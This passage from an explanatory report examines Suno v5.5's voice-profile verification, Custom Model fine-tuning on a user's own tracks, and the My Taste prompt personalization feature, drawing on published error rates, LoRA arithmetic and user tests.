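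Pitch seems to be a large part of the problem. *VoicePalette* (Ng, 2026) describes a system that identifies which member of a pop group sings each line of a song. It was right for 68% to 69% of lines within two semitones of the singer's usual pitch in that song, but for only 39% of lines more than seven semitones away. Training the encoder on matching examples from different registers didn't help, and neither did adjusting the pitch of the input. Choosing among group members is a different task from verification, but a belted chorus can easily be more than seven semitones above a person's speaking voice.

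A change of emotion can cause similar errors even when both recordings are speech. *InterBias-SV* (2026) averaged results from 12 encoders on acted speech. The EER was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 20.0% when the enrollment was neutral and the later recording was sad.

Suno's users enrolled with singing and then spoke. It is less clear whether that order matters, and I would not put much weight on it. *VoxVietnam* (Vu, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) found that enrollment with singing gave the worst results of the three genres tested. In *CN-Celeb*, swapping speech and singing made little difference, and enrolling with singing was slightly better.

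Suno could have trained an encoder for this task. *Line-Level Singer Diarization in Multi-Member Pop Songs* (2026) describes one way to adapt a speech encoder to singing. Training pulls together clips of the same singer and pushes apart clips of different singers, with double weight on people who sing in the same song, because those voices are the most important to tell apart. It also penalizes the encoder for moving too far from its original embeddings, so it keeps what it learned from speech. To adapt this method, Suno would pair clips of the same person speaking and singing.

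Published gains from this kind of training are useful but modest, with error rates falling by roughly a quarter. In *CN-Celeb*, training on many genres instead of interviews alone cut the EER on mixed genres from 16.59% to 12.52%. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with Whispered Speech via Post-Processing* (2026) reports a reduction from 6.77% to 5.27% after fine-tuning an encoder to handle whispered speech. A company with a large private collection of speech and singing by the same people might do much better, but there is no public evidence that Suno has one.

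For a genuine user who kept failing, these results suggest trying a new sample that includes some gentle singing close to their speaking pitch.

### Short phrases, old recordings and unlucky voices

The length of the phrase matters too. Shangguan and colleagues found that when clips were lengthened from half a second to 3 seconds, the average EER fell from 31.2% to 4.7% on VoxCeleb and from 36.1% to 15.6% on CN-Celeb. Suno says only that its phrase is short. A longer one would give the encoder more audio but take the user a few more seconds.

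Using different equipment adds another mismatch. Lena, in the earlier example, sang into her phone in a parked car, and might then have read the phrase into her computer at a desk. Training can greatly reduce this problem. Borodin and colleagues tested their encoder on 26 kinds of degraded audio, and their training reduced the EER from 7.21% to 1.99%.

Voices change, so a user who uploaded an old demo had a further disadvantage that recording live would have avoided. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* measured the effect of this change by comparing speech with speech at a fixed threshold. The better of its two encoders rejected 5.19% of genuine attempts within a day of enrollment and 12.96% after 12 to 15 months.

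Average error rates can also hide large differences between people. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested a general-purpose encoder on professional voice actors, using one threshold for everyone. The false rejection rate was above 20% for 63% of the actors, and the false acceptance rate was above 20% for 47%. The best threshold varied by actor, from 0.60 to 0.75.

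In a separate identification test, the same encoder misidentified female actors 24.5% of the time and male actors 6.3% of the time. The gender labels came from agency websites and covered only 458 of the 1,168 actors. Voice actors are also unusually hard to identify because they change their voices for work. But singers change their voices too, and a check with a low average error rate could still repeatedly refuse a particular singer. Suno has not published error rates by gender, language or type of voice.

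### Could a synthetic voice pass?

When v5.5 came out in March 2026, Terrence O'Brien suggested in The Verge article *Suno leans into customization with v5.5* that existing AI models of celebrity voices might fool the check. The article reports no test of this.

The worry is reasonable in principle. A random phrase protects against existing recordings, but synthetic speech can include new phrases. Speaker verification doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how similar two voices are, and developers of voice cloning try to achieve that similarity. As cloning improves, a similarity score becomes less useful for determining whether a person was speaking.

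Human listeners already have trouble telling the best copies of a singing voice from the real singer. In *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*, listeners' ratings of singer likeness showed no statistically significant difference between five of the voice conversion systems and real recordings. The real recordings scored only around 70%, so the test was not very sensitive. The systems were worse at copying singing style, and reproduced breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato with accuracies of only 37% to 44%.

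These results apply only indirectly to Suno's check, because that check used software to judge a spoken phrase. Software may detect traces of synthesis that people miss, but it may also accept copies that people would recognize as fake.

The usual answer is a separate detector, trained on real and generated speech, that estimates whether a person produced the recording. Such a detector has its own threshold and two error rates, one for the synthetic speech it misses and one for the real speech it flags. If it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine users, it would reject up to 990 more people in the example of 100,000 attempts. Suno may have run such a detector, but it describes checking only the words and the match between voices.

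Yang and colleagues argue that developers should test speaker-recognition systems against synthetic speech, because good results on ordinary recordings don't show how well the systems handle it. Suno has published no such test. I suspect the check stopped most casual misuse, such as a fan uploading a favorite singer's track, but gave much less assurance against someone determined. I'm judging from how such systems work in general, and a good detector could change my assessment.

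### Safeguards after the check

Voice profiles were private, but if a user published a song or shared its link and allowed remixes, other people could remix or cover it, and the user's voice could appear in their versions. Suno's FAQ mentions no further check on those people. To keep their voice to themselves, users had to turn off remixing or avoid publishing or sharing their songs.

Suno also let people report a voice from within the app. This helps mainly with shared songs, because singers are unlikely to hear copies of their voices in songs kept private.

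Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said at the launch of v6 that the company still blocks users from directly prompting for a song in the likeness of a known artist. Blocking names in text prompts doesn't stop someone from uploading a recording of an artist's voice, so Voices needed its own check.

Suno gives no error rates for that check in its launch announcement or its help pages on Voices. It also doesn't say how many profiles people have reported or how many it has removed. Even the two basic error rates, measured on people who both spoke and sang, would show whether the check performed more like the best speech systems, which have an error rate of 0.35%, or closer to the 21.86% found in 2020 when singing was compared with speech.

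## Training a Custom Model on one's own tracks

A Custom Model required more material than a voice profile but less proof of ownership, since the user did not have to read a phrase aloud. The model was tuned to the overall sound of the user's tracks, including their instruments and arrangements.

### Building and using the model

Suno's *Custom Models in v5.5*, a help page, describes the procedure. The user opened the model menu on the Create page, chose Create Custom Model and uploaded tracks one at a time or in bulk. After uploading at least six, they clicked Create Custom Model and waited about two to five minutes. The new model then appeared in the model menu. The user selected it instead of ordinary v5.5 and entered lyrics and a style prompt as usual.

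Each Pro or Premier subscriber could have up to three models. Users couldn't share them, so two members of a band with separate accounts would each have had to train their own. Feld (2026) reports in *Suno Custom Models Review* that users could add or drop a track only by deleting the model and building a new one.

Suno required users to own the rights to every song they uploaded, which is a stricter condition than having written it. Jack Righteous points out that a track may involve collaborators, samples, leased beats, session performers or a label. For example, a singer who leased a beat for one release should check whether the lease also allows training a model on it. Uploading also gave Suno a licence to the tracks.

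According to Feld, Suno enforced the rule with a user declaration and an automatic copyright check on each upload. The check sometimes flagged tracks that users did own, and uploading an instrumental version or another take could get around this. Failures to flag someone else's track are harder to notice. Software that matches uploads against known recordings can't recognize an unreleased track or a little-known artist's song that is missing from its database. Someone could therefore have trained a model on another musician's work, and the musician would have had no way to find out.

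It is unclear how much a Custom Model learned about the singer. Feld writes that it did not learn vocal identity, while Sonilo's guide, described below, lists vocal tone among the things it learned. Suno doesn't address the question on its help page. Since Suno's models don't handle vocals separately, it would be surprising if one trained on six songs by the same singer learned nothing about the voice. A user who wanted to hear their own voice still had good reason to add a voice profile.

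### How six songs can change a large model

Six songs are far too few to teach a network what a chorus is or how a bass line fits a chord. Gong and colleagues, for example, trained ACE-Step 1.5 on more than 27 million samples. But a trained network has already learned these things, and fine-tuning only has to make some of its possible outputs more likely.

For a model that writes tokens in order, as Suno's does, the training program turns each of the user's tracks into tokens and has the network predict them one by one. It measures the average error, called the loss:

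loss = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1 | text) + log P(token 2 | token 1, text) + … ]

N is the number of tokens. If the network gives a probability of 5% to the token that comes next in the user's track, that token contributes 3.0 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 20%, the contribution falls to 1.6. The program makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to reduce the loss, and the network gradually assigns higher probability to sounds like those in the tracks.

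The simplest method is full fine-tuning, in which training can change every weight in the generating network. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) describes fine-tuning two sizes each of the open models MusicGen and InspireMusic this way. The networks had between 420 million and 3.3 billion trainable weights. They trained on 30,000 ten-second segments (about 83 hours of music) for 7,500 steps, or four passes through the set.

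Full fine-tuning is also possible with very little music. *TrueMuse* (2026) describes tuning three generators on one, three or six clips by changing the main network and leaving parts such as the text encoder unchanged. With six clips, training took 1,500 steps of four clips each, so the network was trained on each clip about 1,000 times. The training prompts contained a rare word, "sks", which the network learned to associate with the clips, so later prompts could use it to request that musician or style.

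One disadvantage is that every user needs a full copy of the network. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Music-Source-Separation-Training (MSST)* (2026), a paper on software for separating recordings into stems, explains that LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. A program can store the matrices separately and apply them on top of the shared model.

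A matrix is a grid of weights, and a network contains many of them. If W is one of the original matrices, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Multiplied together, they make a grid of the same size as W. Training changes only A and B. Their shared inner dimension is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the change can be.

Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, and the rank is 64:

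- W contains 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304 weights.
- B contains 2,048 × 64 = 131,072 weights.
- A contains 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 weights.

The adapter has 262,144 weights, or 6.25% of the number in W. At rank 8 it would have 32,768, or less than 1%.

The share of the whole network is usually smaller still, because engineers attach adapters to only some of the matrices. *Lo-Fi*, published by the user ryanontheinside on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is a rank-64 adapter that makes ACE-Step 1.5 produce lo-fi hip hop. The file is 88 megabytes. If each weight takes two bytes, it holds about 44 million weights, roughly 2% of the 2 billion in the audio network. It was trained for 7,500 steps on 15 synthetic tracks totaling 52 minutes.

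The program can also multiply BA by a number before adding it to W, which makes the style stronger or weaker. The tested range for the lo-fi adapter is 0.3 to 1.0. Suno's instructions for Custom Models mention no comparable control.

Several adapters can share one network. *ACE-Step* (2025), the paper on the version before 1.5, describes separate adapters for rap, unaccompanied vocals and instrumental samples. The rap adapter was trained on hip-hop with an emphasis on Chinese, but its vocal style could also be used in other genres.

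The third method is conditioning, in which the network follows reference tracks each time it makes a song. The developer has to train the network only once to use such references, and after that a new user only has to supply a recording. *MuseControlLite* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added 85 million trainable weights to the open model Stable Audio Open so that it could follow reference audio or a melody.

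A song generator can copy a reference too closely. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that can follow the melody of an existing song. In some of its training examples, a single chorus melody represents every chorus in the song, which encourages the network to use the melody as a guide instead of copying the original moment by moment.

The table compares the published examples of tuning.

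| Model tuned | What training changed | Material | Amount of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MusicGen and InspireMusic | All weights in the generating network | 30,000 segments (83 hours) | 7,500 steps |
| AudioLDM2, Mustango and Stable Audio | The main network | 6 clips | 1,500 steps |
| ACE-Step 1.5, lo-fi adapter | Added weights | 15 tracks (52 minutes) | 7,500 steps |
| ACE-Step 1.5, tutorial example | Added weights | 13 tracks | 500 passes through the set |
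| ACE-Step 1.5, developers' example | Added weights | 8 songs | 1 hour on one graphics card |

The last two rows come from the developers of ACE-Step 1.5. They show that tuning on a handful of songs is practical, but there is much less evidence on how good the results are. Gong and colleagues evaluate the general model in their paper, but not versions tuned on a few songs.

*MuQ-Eval* (2026), which describes a network that scores the quality of generated music, offers some indirect evidence that adapters suit small collections. With 100 training clips, the correlation between the network's scores and the reference ratings was 0.757 with an adapter and 0.635 with the main network frozen. With about 1,540 clips, the two were practically equal. But the two versions also differed in how training measured error, and judging music is a different task from making it.

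### What the short training time suggests

Suno has not disclosed how it trains Custom Models. Its v5.5 release note and *What's new in v6?* both suggest fine-tuning. In the latter, Suno invites users to "fine-tune v6 on your own tracks", but a short description for customers may use the word loosely.

The wait of two to five minutes fits well with training an adapter. Gong and colleagues say that ACE-Step 1.5 can learn from eight songs in an hour on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. ACE-Step's *LoRA Training Tutorial* describes a variant called LoKr, which builds the added matrix differently and often cuts an hour of training to about five minutes. Suno presumably had faster chips and could use several at once.

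Home users have needed much longer. ExpSoft's *From 17 s/step to 2.76 s/step* (2026) describes training an adapter for the older ACE-Step on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. At 17 seconds per step, a run of 5,000 steps took about a day. ExpSoft reduced this to under four hours, partly by computing the frozen encoders' outputs once and saving them. At the faster speed, five minutes would allow only 108 steps, or 18 passes through six songs at one song per step. The ACE-Step tutorial uses hundreds of passes.

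ExpSoft's file sizes also show why a company would prefer adapters. An adapter, which stores only the added weights, took up 190 megabytes, while a full checkpoint took up 10 gigabytes. If all of Suno's 2 million subscribers had filled their three slots, files of these sizes would total about 1.1 petabytes for adapters and 60 petabytes for full copies. Few subscribers will have trained three models, and the file sizes for Suno's own network are unknown, but a ratio of more than 50 to 1 would matter even with far fewer models.

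The short wait doesn't rule out the other methods. Suno's models are fairly small, by Shulman's account, and a few hundred steps of full fine-tuning on data-center chips could fit into five minutes. Conditioning would probably need only seconds to encode the tracks, but the wait may have included a copyright check, lyric transcription or a queue for a free chip. The later automatic upgrade of Custom Models to v6 doesn't settle which method Suno used either, because Suno could have kept the tracks and trained again. The wait does rule out anything like the months of work that go into a new model, and users should not have expected six songs to give v5.5 abilities that it lacked.

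### Choosing the tracks

People who have used the feature mainly advise choosing tracks that belong together. Feld recommends 10 to 15 consistent tracks over 30 that cover three genres and four periods of production. Tunesona's *Suno V5.5 Guide* recommends a separate model for each style. Neither supports this with a controlled comparison, but the advice makes sense because each track pulls the model's weights toward its own sound during training. A set that is half folk and half techno may therefore pull the weights in conflicting directions.

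A network can learn two styles from a mixed set of songs if the text paired with each song distinguishes them. In the ACE-Step tutorial, each song comes with its lyrics and may also have a description, tempo, key and time signature. The tutorial says users must correct automatic transcriptions of the lyrics by hand. With good descriptions, the network can connect the banjo with "folk" and the drum machine with "techno". Users don't write descriptions in Suno's procedure, so any that it used were presumably generated automatically. Training a separate model for each style avoids relying on them.

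More tracks should still help if they are consistent. A picture caption in Sonilo's *Suno v5.5 Custom Models* describes a Suno screen that recommended 24 or more songs for the best results. Feld preferred 10 to 15, but was comparing a small consistent set with a larger mixed one, so someone with 24 songs in one style had little reason to leave half out.

A consistent set also needs some variety. If all six tracks are in A minor at 80 beats per minute, the training data doesn't show whether the key and tempo are part of the artist's style or a coincidence. The best set would probably keep the features the user wants in every new song, such as the guitar sound and the drum mix, and vary the rest.

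Feld also warns against mixing finished masters with demos, because the model will average the two. This could happen because training rewards the network for reproducing everything in a recording, including microphone hiss as well as the melody. *acestep vocals lora* shows this with another model. Its adapter learned unaccompanied singing from 1,314 clips made by a different song generator and, according to its documentation, inherits that generator's artifacts and biases. Suno asked for tracks made outside Suno, which would have helped avoid the same problem.

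A songwriter who likes the sound of rough home recordings could train a model only on demos. Feld considers stylistic consistency more important than fidelity, and a model trained on lo-fi sketches should produce lo-fi songs.

Suppose Lena, the singer in the earlier example, has 15 recordings: nine finished acoustic country songs, four synth-pop songs and two country demos recorded on her phone. She should start with the nine finished songs. The four synth-pop songs are too few for a second model, and adding the demos would give her only two more tracks and could make the model sound worse. If all nine songs are slow ballads, the model will probably be less useful for fast songs, so she should record a few fast ones before training it again.

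### When the model learns the songs too well

A network that trains for too long on a few songs overfits, meaning it begins to learn the songs themselves instead of what they have in common. Developers detect overfitting by keeping some music out of the training set and comparing the loss on the two sets. At first, both losses fall. When the loss keeps falling for the training songs but starts to rise for the held-out music, the network is learning details that don't carry over to new music.

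Small sets, such as one of six songs, are especially prone to this because the network trains on the same songs so many times. The ACE-Step tutorial suggests about 800 passes for 10 to 20 songs and 500 for about 100 songs. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that audio diffusion models memorize more of their training data as the training set shrinks.

Users can't see the loss, so they have to listen for signs of overfitting. The most obvious sign is a new song that repeats a melody, riff or phrase from an uploaded track. Another is that different prompts produce nearly the same song. A user might ask for a waltz and get the four beats per bar of the training songs, or ask for a piano ballad and get the usual electric guitar. A Custom Model is meant to narrow the output somewhat, but the narrowing becomes a fault when the model stops following clear instructions. Users could still select ordinary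 v5.5 for everything else.

*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a paper on generating written notes instead of audio, offers a way to separate copying from a shared style. It writes two melodies as strings of symbols and computes

melody similarity = 1 − error rate

where the error rate is the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the string. The test then compares each new melody with the two closest training melodies. Suppose the similarities are 0.90 and 0.35. The new song has probably copied the first track, because it is far closer to that one than to any other. Similarities of 0.50 and 0.48 would be more typical of a new melody in the same style. Using this test on Suno songs would require transcribing the melodies first.

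Copying is also possible when a model only conditions on a reference. *YuE* (2025) describes a test in which the model received 30-second prompts and the original lyrics of songs from its training set. In a comparison of 1,200 training songs with 1,200 generated ones, the most similar 1% of pairs were much less alike than cover versions and their originals. This is reassuring about YuE, but it is weak evidence about a model tuned on six songs, because YuE was trained on a very large collection.

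Developers can reduce overfitting by stopping training earlier, using a lower rank or applying dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step so that the network can't rely on a few exact details. *Side-Step Queue Manager*, a guide to a community tool for training ACE-Step adapters, recommends a dropout rate of 0.1 in most cases and 0.2 to 0.3 for sets of one to ten songs. Suno's instructions mention no such settings. If a Custom Model kept repeating itself, the user's main options were to rebuild it with more tracks or more varied ones.

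### What testers heard

In the most detailed test, from Sonilo's guide, the tester uploaded eight original tracks, generated 12 times with the same model and judged that eight of the 12 results fitted the intended style. In a smaller trial based on eight tracks from a past project, three of four new versions could have belonged to the original set.

Eight out of 12 is 67%, but with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 86%. The guide doesn't give the prompts or compare the results with ordinary v5.5, which might also have produced several suitable songs from a good description. It also gives the number of uploads as six in its summary and eight elsewhere. Sonilo is a vendor, and it mainly criticizes Custom Models for being unable to fit music to a video.

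Tunesona's test compared a Custom Model with v5.5. The tester trained the model on eight lo-fi hip-hop tracks, then gave both models the same prompt. The Custom Model's songs were closer to the tester's style and taste. The guide doesn't include the prompt or the number of songs, and the tester knew which model had made each one. Tunesona sells a competing music generator, though the result favors Suno's feature.

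Feld reports that producers were split. Beatmakers and electronic musicians with a consistent sound were mostly positive, and noticed that the models picked up details such as dry kick drums, reverb length and a preference for half-time bridges. Songwriters and producers who work with bands found that the models captured texture and arrangement but did less well with the parts of a song that depend on lyrics and vocal performance. Feld doesn't name the producers or say how many tests there were. The site that published the review sells courses and promotes other music products.

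According to all three accounts, a Custom Model could move v5.5 toward a consistent instrumental style, but none measures how far. The 67% figure does not establish a general success rate.

### What a model cost

The newsletter Roo Knows, whose author sells prompt packs for Suno users, reported in its September 2026 coverage of v6 that training a Custom Model costs 100 credits. It is unclear whether that price ever applied to v5.5.

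Users of v5.5 may have been able to train Custom Models at no extra cost. Suno's help page on the feature mentions no training fee, and its pricing page listed Custom Models as part of the Pro plan, without a separate charge, in April 2026 and in the same wording in June. Suno's *v6 FAQ* gives the price of a generation but not of training a model. However, a fee could have appeared only on the screen where users created a model.

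If the reported price of 100 credits is right, it is modest, since the same credits would otherwise pay for 10 generations, or 20 songs. Roo Knows gives the figure as 20 generations because it counts each song as one.

| | Pro, $10 a month | Premier, $30 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly credits | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| One model (100 credits) | 4% of the month's credits, worth 40 cents | 1%, worth 30 cents |
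| Three models (300 credits) | 12%, worth $1.20 | 3%, worth 90 cents |

Adobe's Firefly service has a similar arrangement for images. Training a custom model costs 500 credits, and each image costs 20.

Each rebuild would presumably cost another 100 credits. A Pro subscriber who trained a model, disliked it and tried again with better tracks would have spent 200 credits, or 80 cents, on training. Most of the effort would go into choosing and preparing the tracks.

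## How My Taste personalizes a style prompt

My Taste needed no uploads, because Suno built it from what people already did on the site.

### From a few words to a long prompt

According to Suno's help page *My Taste*, users entered a few styles in the Styles box on the Create page, then clicked the Magic Wand at the top right of the box. This produced a longer description that reflected their "listening and creation habits". Someone who played a lot of other people's metal songs on Suno might therefore find metal in their prompts even if they had never made a metal song.

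Besides favorite genres and moods, Suno's release note lists "references" among the things My Taste learned, without explaining the word.

The process has two steps:

long prompt = prompt writer(short prompt, taste profile)

song = music model(lyrics, long prompt)

As documented, My Taste affects only the first step. Suno doesn't say that My Taste changes the music model's weights, as fine-tuning a Custom Model would. A language model probably writes the prompt, since Shulman says Suno uses such models to expand style descriptions.

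Users who wrote their own style prompt and never clicked the wand got no personalization from My Taste. Those who clicked it could read and edit the result before spending any credits. If one user copied another's long prompt and used the same settings, both should have had the same chance of getting a given song. Suno also promises a "more personalized experience" in general terms, but the wand is the only use of My Taste it describes.

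In an invented example, Lena, the country singer from earlier, and Omar, who mostly makes dance music, both enter "indie pop, summer" and click the wand.

| | Lena | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | Slow acoustic country songs | Fast electronic dance tracks |
| Short prompt | indie pop, summer | indie pop, summer |
| Long prompt | Warm indie pop with fingerpicked guitar, brushed drums and a touch of pedal steel, relaxed tempo, nostalgic summer mood, intimate vocal | Bright indie pop with pulsing synth bass and a steady dance beat, 122 beats per minute, euphoric summer mood, airy layered vocals |

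Both long prompts keep the genre and the season. They differ only in details the short prompt left open, such as the instruments and tempo. If Lena wants a fast song for a beach party, she can replace "relaxed tempo" and delete the pedal steel, or add "fast, synths" to her short prompt so that My Taste fills in less.

### Two claims that Suno's pages don't support

Suno never mentions rejected songs in its descriptions of My Taste, though one claim is that the feature silently learned from every song a user rejected. We Rave You (2026), a music site, calls My Taste "passive personalization" that learns from a user's interactions. This description is reasonable, because the feature was on by default and users didn't have to fill in a questionnaire. But "interactions" is too vague to establish that every deleted or skipped song counted.

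The claim may come from confusing My Taste, which is specific to one account, with how Suno improves the models that many people share. Suno trains those models on signals about which of two songs a user preferred.

Rejections would also be hard to interpret, because a user might skip a song for its genre, a mispronounced word or a dull chorus. In *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could learn a listener's taste from rankings without explanations. The model wrote three short pieces per round for 20 rounds, and a simulated listener with a hidden criterion ranked them against the best piece so far. The 480 runs covered 16 criteria and 30 starting pieces.

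On average, this closed 52% of the gap between the starting piece and a perfect score. The best of 60 varied pieces written without any feedback closed 62%. Rankings gave a clear advantage on only two of the 16 criteria, and the model was close to chance at predicting which unfamiliar music the listener would prefer. Real listeners' preferences differ from criteria such as every note being a G, but the result is a good reason to doubt that Suno could learn much from a few skipped songs.

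Suno says users could view, edit or disable My Taste from the menu under their profile picture, so the other claim, that they couldn't edit it, is wrong.

### Three ways to learn what people like

Published systems learn preferences in three main ways, and a service can combine them.

The first is to store a profile of each user. Spotify's version draws on recent listening, top tracks and artists, and activity in the app, according to *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023). It also includes an embedding, a list of numbers that places the user among other listeners. Embeddings are hard to edit by hand, so Spotify has added other controls. Users can exclude playlists from the profile, and according to the help page *Taste Profile*, a newer test feature lets some subscribers type what they want to change. Because users could edit My Taste, at least part of it was probably in words too.

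The second way is to rewrite the user's prompts. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that uses the user's past conversations and feedback to improve a new request, without changing the model that answers it. My Taste appears to combine a stored profile with this kind of rewriting.

The third way is to train on human ratings. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a scoring network trained on about 22,000 pairs of clips for which people had chosen a favorite. For each pair, training minimized

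loss = −log σ(score of the preferred clip − score of the other clip)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If one clip scores 1 point higher than another, the network gives it a 73% chance of being the favorite. On pairs held out of training, the higher-scoring clip was the favorite 70.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No single score could be right every time, because listeners disagree.

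Kim and colleagues then used the scores to train a music generator. In one step, they generated about 630 clips, kept the best tenth, judged partly by this score, and trained the generator further on those. The average score rose from 0.03 to 0.52, though they had used the same score to help choose the clips. Because the network tended to give higher scores to recordings with vocals, a generator meant for instrumental music learned to add voice-like noises. Scoring only the instrumental part of each training clip reduced the problem.

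Ratings from many people can make a model better for the average listener, but they don't show what Lena in particular wants. A profile can, and it is much easier to update than a model.

### A test of personalized prompts on Suno v5

The closest published test of this approach is *PAG-Agent* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used Suno v5, the version before v5.5, as one of its two music generators. The 100 participants each supplied ten favorite songs and details such as their age, occupation and cultural background. From eight of the songs and these details, a language model that can process audio wrote a profile that included styles to avoid. A second language model used the profile to write instructions for each track of an album.

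Fifty of the participants later rated albums on a scale of 1 to 5 without being told that any of the music was personalized. They rated the musicality, regardless of their own taste, and separately rated how much they liked the music.

| How the prompts were written | Musicality | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic prompt, with nothing about the listener | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| In one step from the listener's songs and details | 4.42 | 4.12 |
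| From a profile based on the same information | 4.40 | 4.76 |

The profile raised the preference rating by 1.08 points over the generic prompt, while musicality barely changed. The one-step method had the same information but produced less than half of this gain, so most of the improvement came from organizing the information into a profile first. These results suggest that better prompts alone can make a generator's music more appealing to a particular person.

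The study by Mao and colleagues doesn't show that My Taste achieved the same result. Its participants chose their favorites from all music and gave personal details that Suno doesn't mention using, while My Taste relied on what people did on Suno. The study reports no margins of error for the ratings, and each album's cover art and short text may have influenced the raters.

An automatic score in the same paper measured how well the music matched a description based on both the songs and the personal details. With Suno v5 and 25 of the participants, the score was 0.60 using only songs, 0.61 using only details and 0.74 using both. This suggests that the details helped as much as the songs, but using both had a built-in advantage because the description was based on both.

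### How past choices can narrow new songs

Mao and colleagues collected each person's favorites once, but a service that keeps learning can also learn from songs it helped to make. If Lena accepts a prompt with fingerpicked guitar, her next profile may contain more acoustic music, which makes guitar more likely in the next prompt. Suno doesn't say whether My Taste counted words added by the wand as the user's own habits, and so learned partly from its own suggestions.

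How much this matters depends on the rule for filling in missing details. Suppose a user has made six acoustic songs and four electronic ones, and never specifies the instruments. If the wand always adds the most common choice, the next ten songs will all be acoustic, raising the acoustic share from 60% to 80%, and ten more will raise it to 87%. If the wand instead adds acoustic instruments 60% of the time, the share will stay at 60% on average. Suno hasn't disclosed its rule, so it is not certain that My Taste narrowed anyone's music.

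Nobody appears to have measured this for My Taste. The closest evidence is probably *MemBubble*, in which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how stored preferences affect language models' answers. They wrote 1,000 open-ended questions, each on the same general topic as one of the user's stated preferences but about a different situation. A musical equivalent would be a system that has stored Lena's love of country ballads when she asks for a song for a children's party.

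Each of six language models answered every question ten times. Tan and colleagues sorted the answers into kinds and measured their variety by entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers of one kind. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, while five kinds with two answers each give 2.32. Entropy averaged over five systems for storing preferences was 34% lower than with no history. All ten answers were of the same kind for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% without any history.

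Giving the models the full text of past conversations barely reduced variety on average. The narrowing seems to come from condensing the history or selecting from it, perhaps because a few preferences then stand out. A short list of favorite genres and moods could similarly narrow the wand's output, though Tan and colleagues tested text answers, not music.

Research on recommendations is more mixed. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of listening based on the histories of 366 Last.fm users. Each simulated user's listening became less varied over time under all eight recommendation methods, even when users ignored the recommendations. Those who followed the recommendations more ended up with more varied listening. The simulation also drew 40% of the options for independent choices from each user's past favorites, so some narrowing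 was built in.

*PersonaAct* (2026) tested real short-video apps with simulated users. After 800 interactions, the variety of categories had fallen by 20% for one user and 40% for another. Two users are too few to give a typical figure.

Choosing favorites does not always reduce variety. *TuneJury* (2026), which describes the scoring network that Kim and colleagues used, compared taking one clip per prompt with taking the highest-scoring of 32. The highest-scoring clips were more varied for two generators and about equally varied for two others. Repeatedly training on the best clips seems to be a bigger problem than choosing them. When nothing in the training protected variety, repeated rounds gave worse results than a single round.

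### Noticing and countering it

The long prompt is visible, so users could check for narrowing before making a song. A simple test is to enter several unrelated styles, such as "dark techno", "string quartet" and "children's song", and click the wand for each. If "warm" and "nostalgic" appear in all three results, they probably come from the profile or from the prompt-writing model's own tendencies. Repeating the test with My Taste disabled helps show which. Clicking several times in each setting makes the comparison more reliable, because language models usually produce different outputs for the same request.

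The easiest remedy was to delete the unwanted words, which fixed one song but left the profile unchanged. A user who kept deleting the same words could edit My Taste or turn it off. Asking for "something different" was probably less reliable, since Tan and colleagues found that simple steps by users did not restore the lost variety.

An edited profile might also drift back as Suno learned from new songs. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at YouTube Music. A boost for new releases on the homepage made them appear much more often at first, but the effect disappeared within days as the rest of the system adjusted. Correcting the training for where items had appeared on the screen raised engagement with music new to the user by 4.7%. Suno doesn't say whether edits to My Taste were permanent, so users had reason to check them later.

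Prompt expansion can also aim for variety. *POET* (2025) describes a tool that finds what generated images have in common, then expands the prompt to vary those features while staying close to the original request. Users can do the same for songs by hand. If their last five songs were all slow and built around a guitar, the next prompt could ask for a fast song with brass and organ.

Some sameness will remain because it comes from the music model. *MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) tested three open generators with 10,000 prompts from each of five methods, one of which left the prompt blank. The choice of generator affected the music more than the prompting method did, and each generator had its own tendencies, such as favoring certain tempos or standard band line-ups. The study did not include Suno, but if v5.5 had similar tendencies, turning off My Taste would not have removed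 them. In v6, users can also try v6-wild, which Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) describes as less predictable, or the new Variety slider that Blake Crosley lists.

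## Testing whether the songs are better and closer to the user

Thousands of blind votes show whether listeners preferred v5.5 to v5. But nobody appears to have published a blind test of whether a voice profile sounds like its owner, or whether a Custom Model sounds like its maker's catalogue. Users can run one for less than $2 in credits.

### v5.5 against v5

The simplest measure of quality is paired preference. A listener hears two songs made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks one. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, collects such votes and turns them into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, the ratings predict future votes:

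P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

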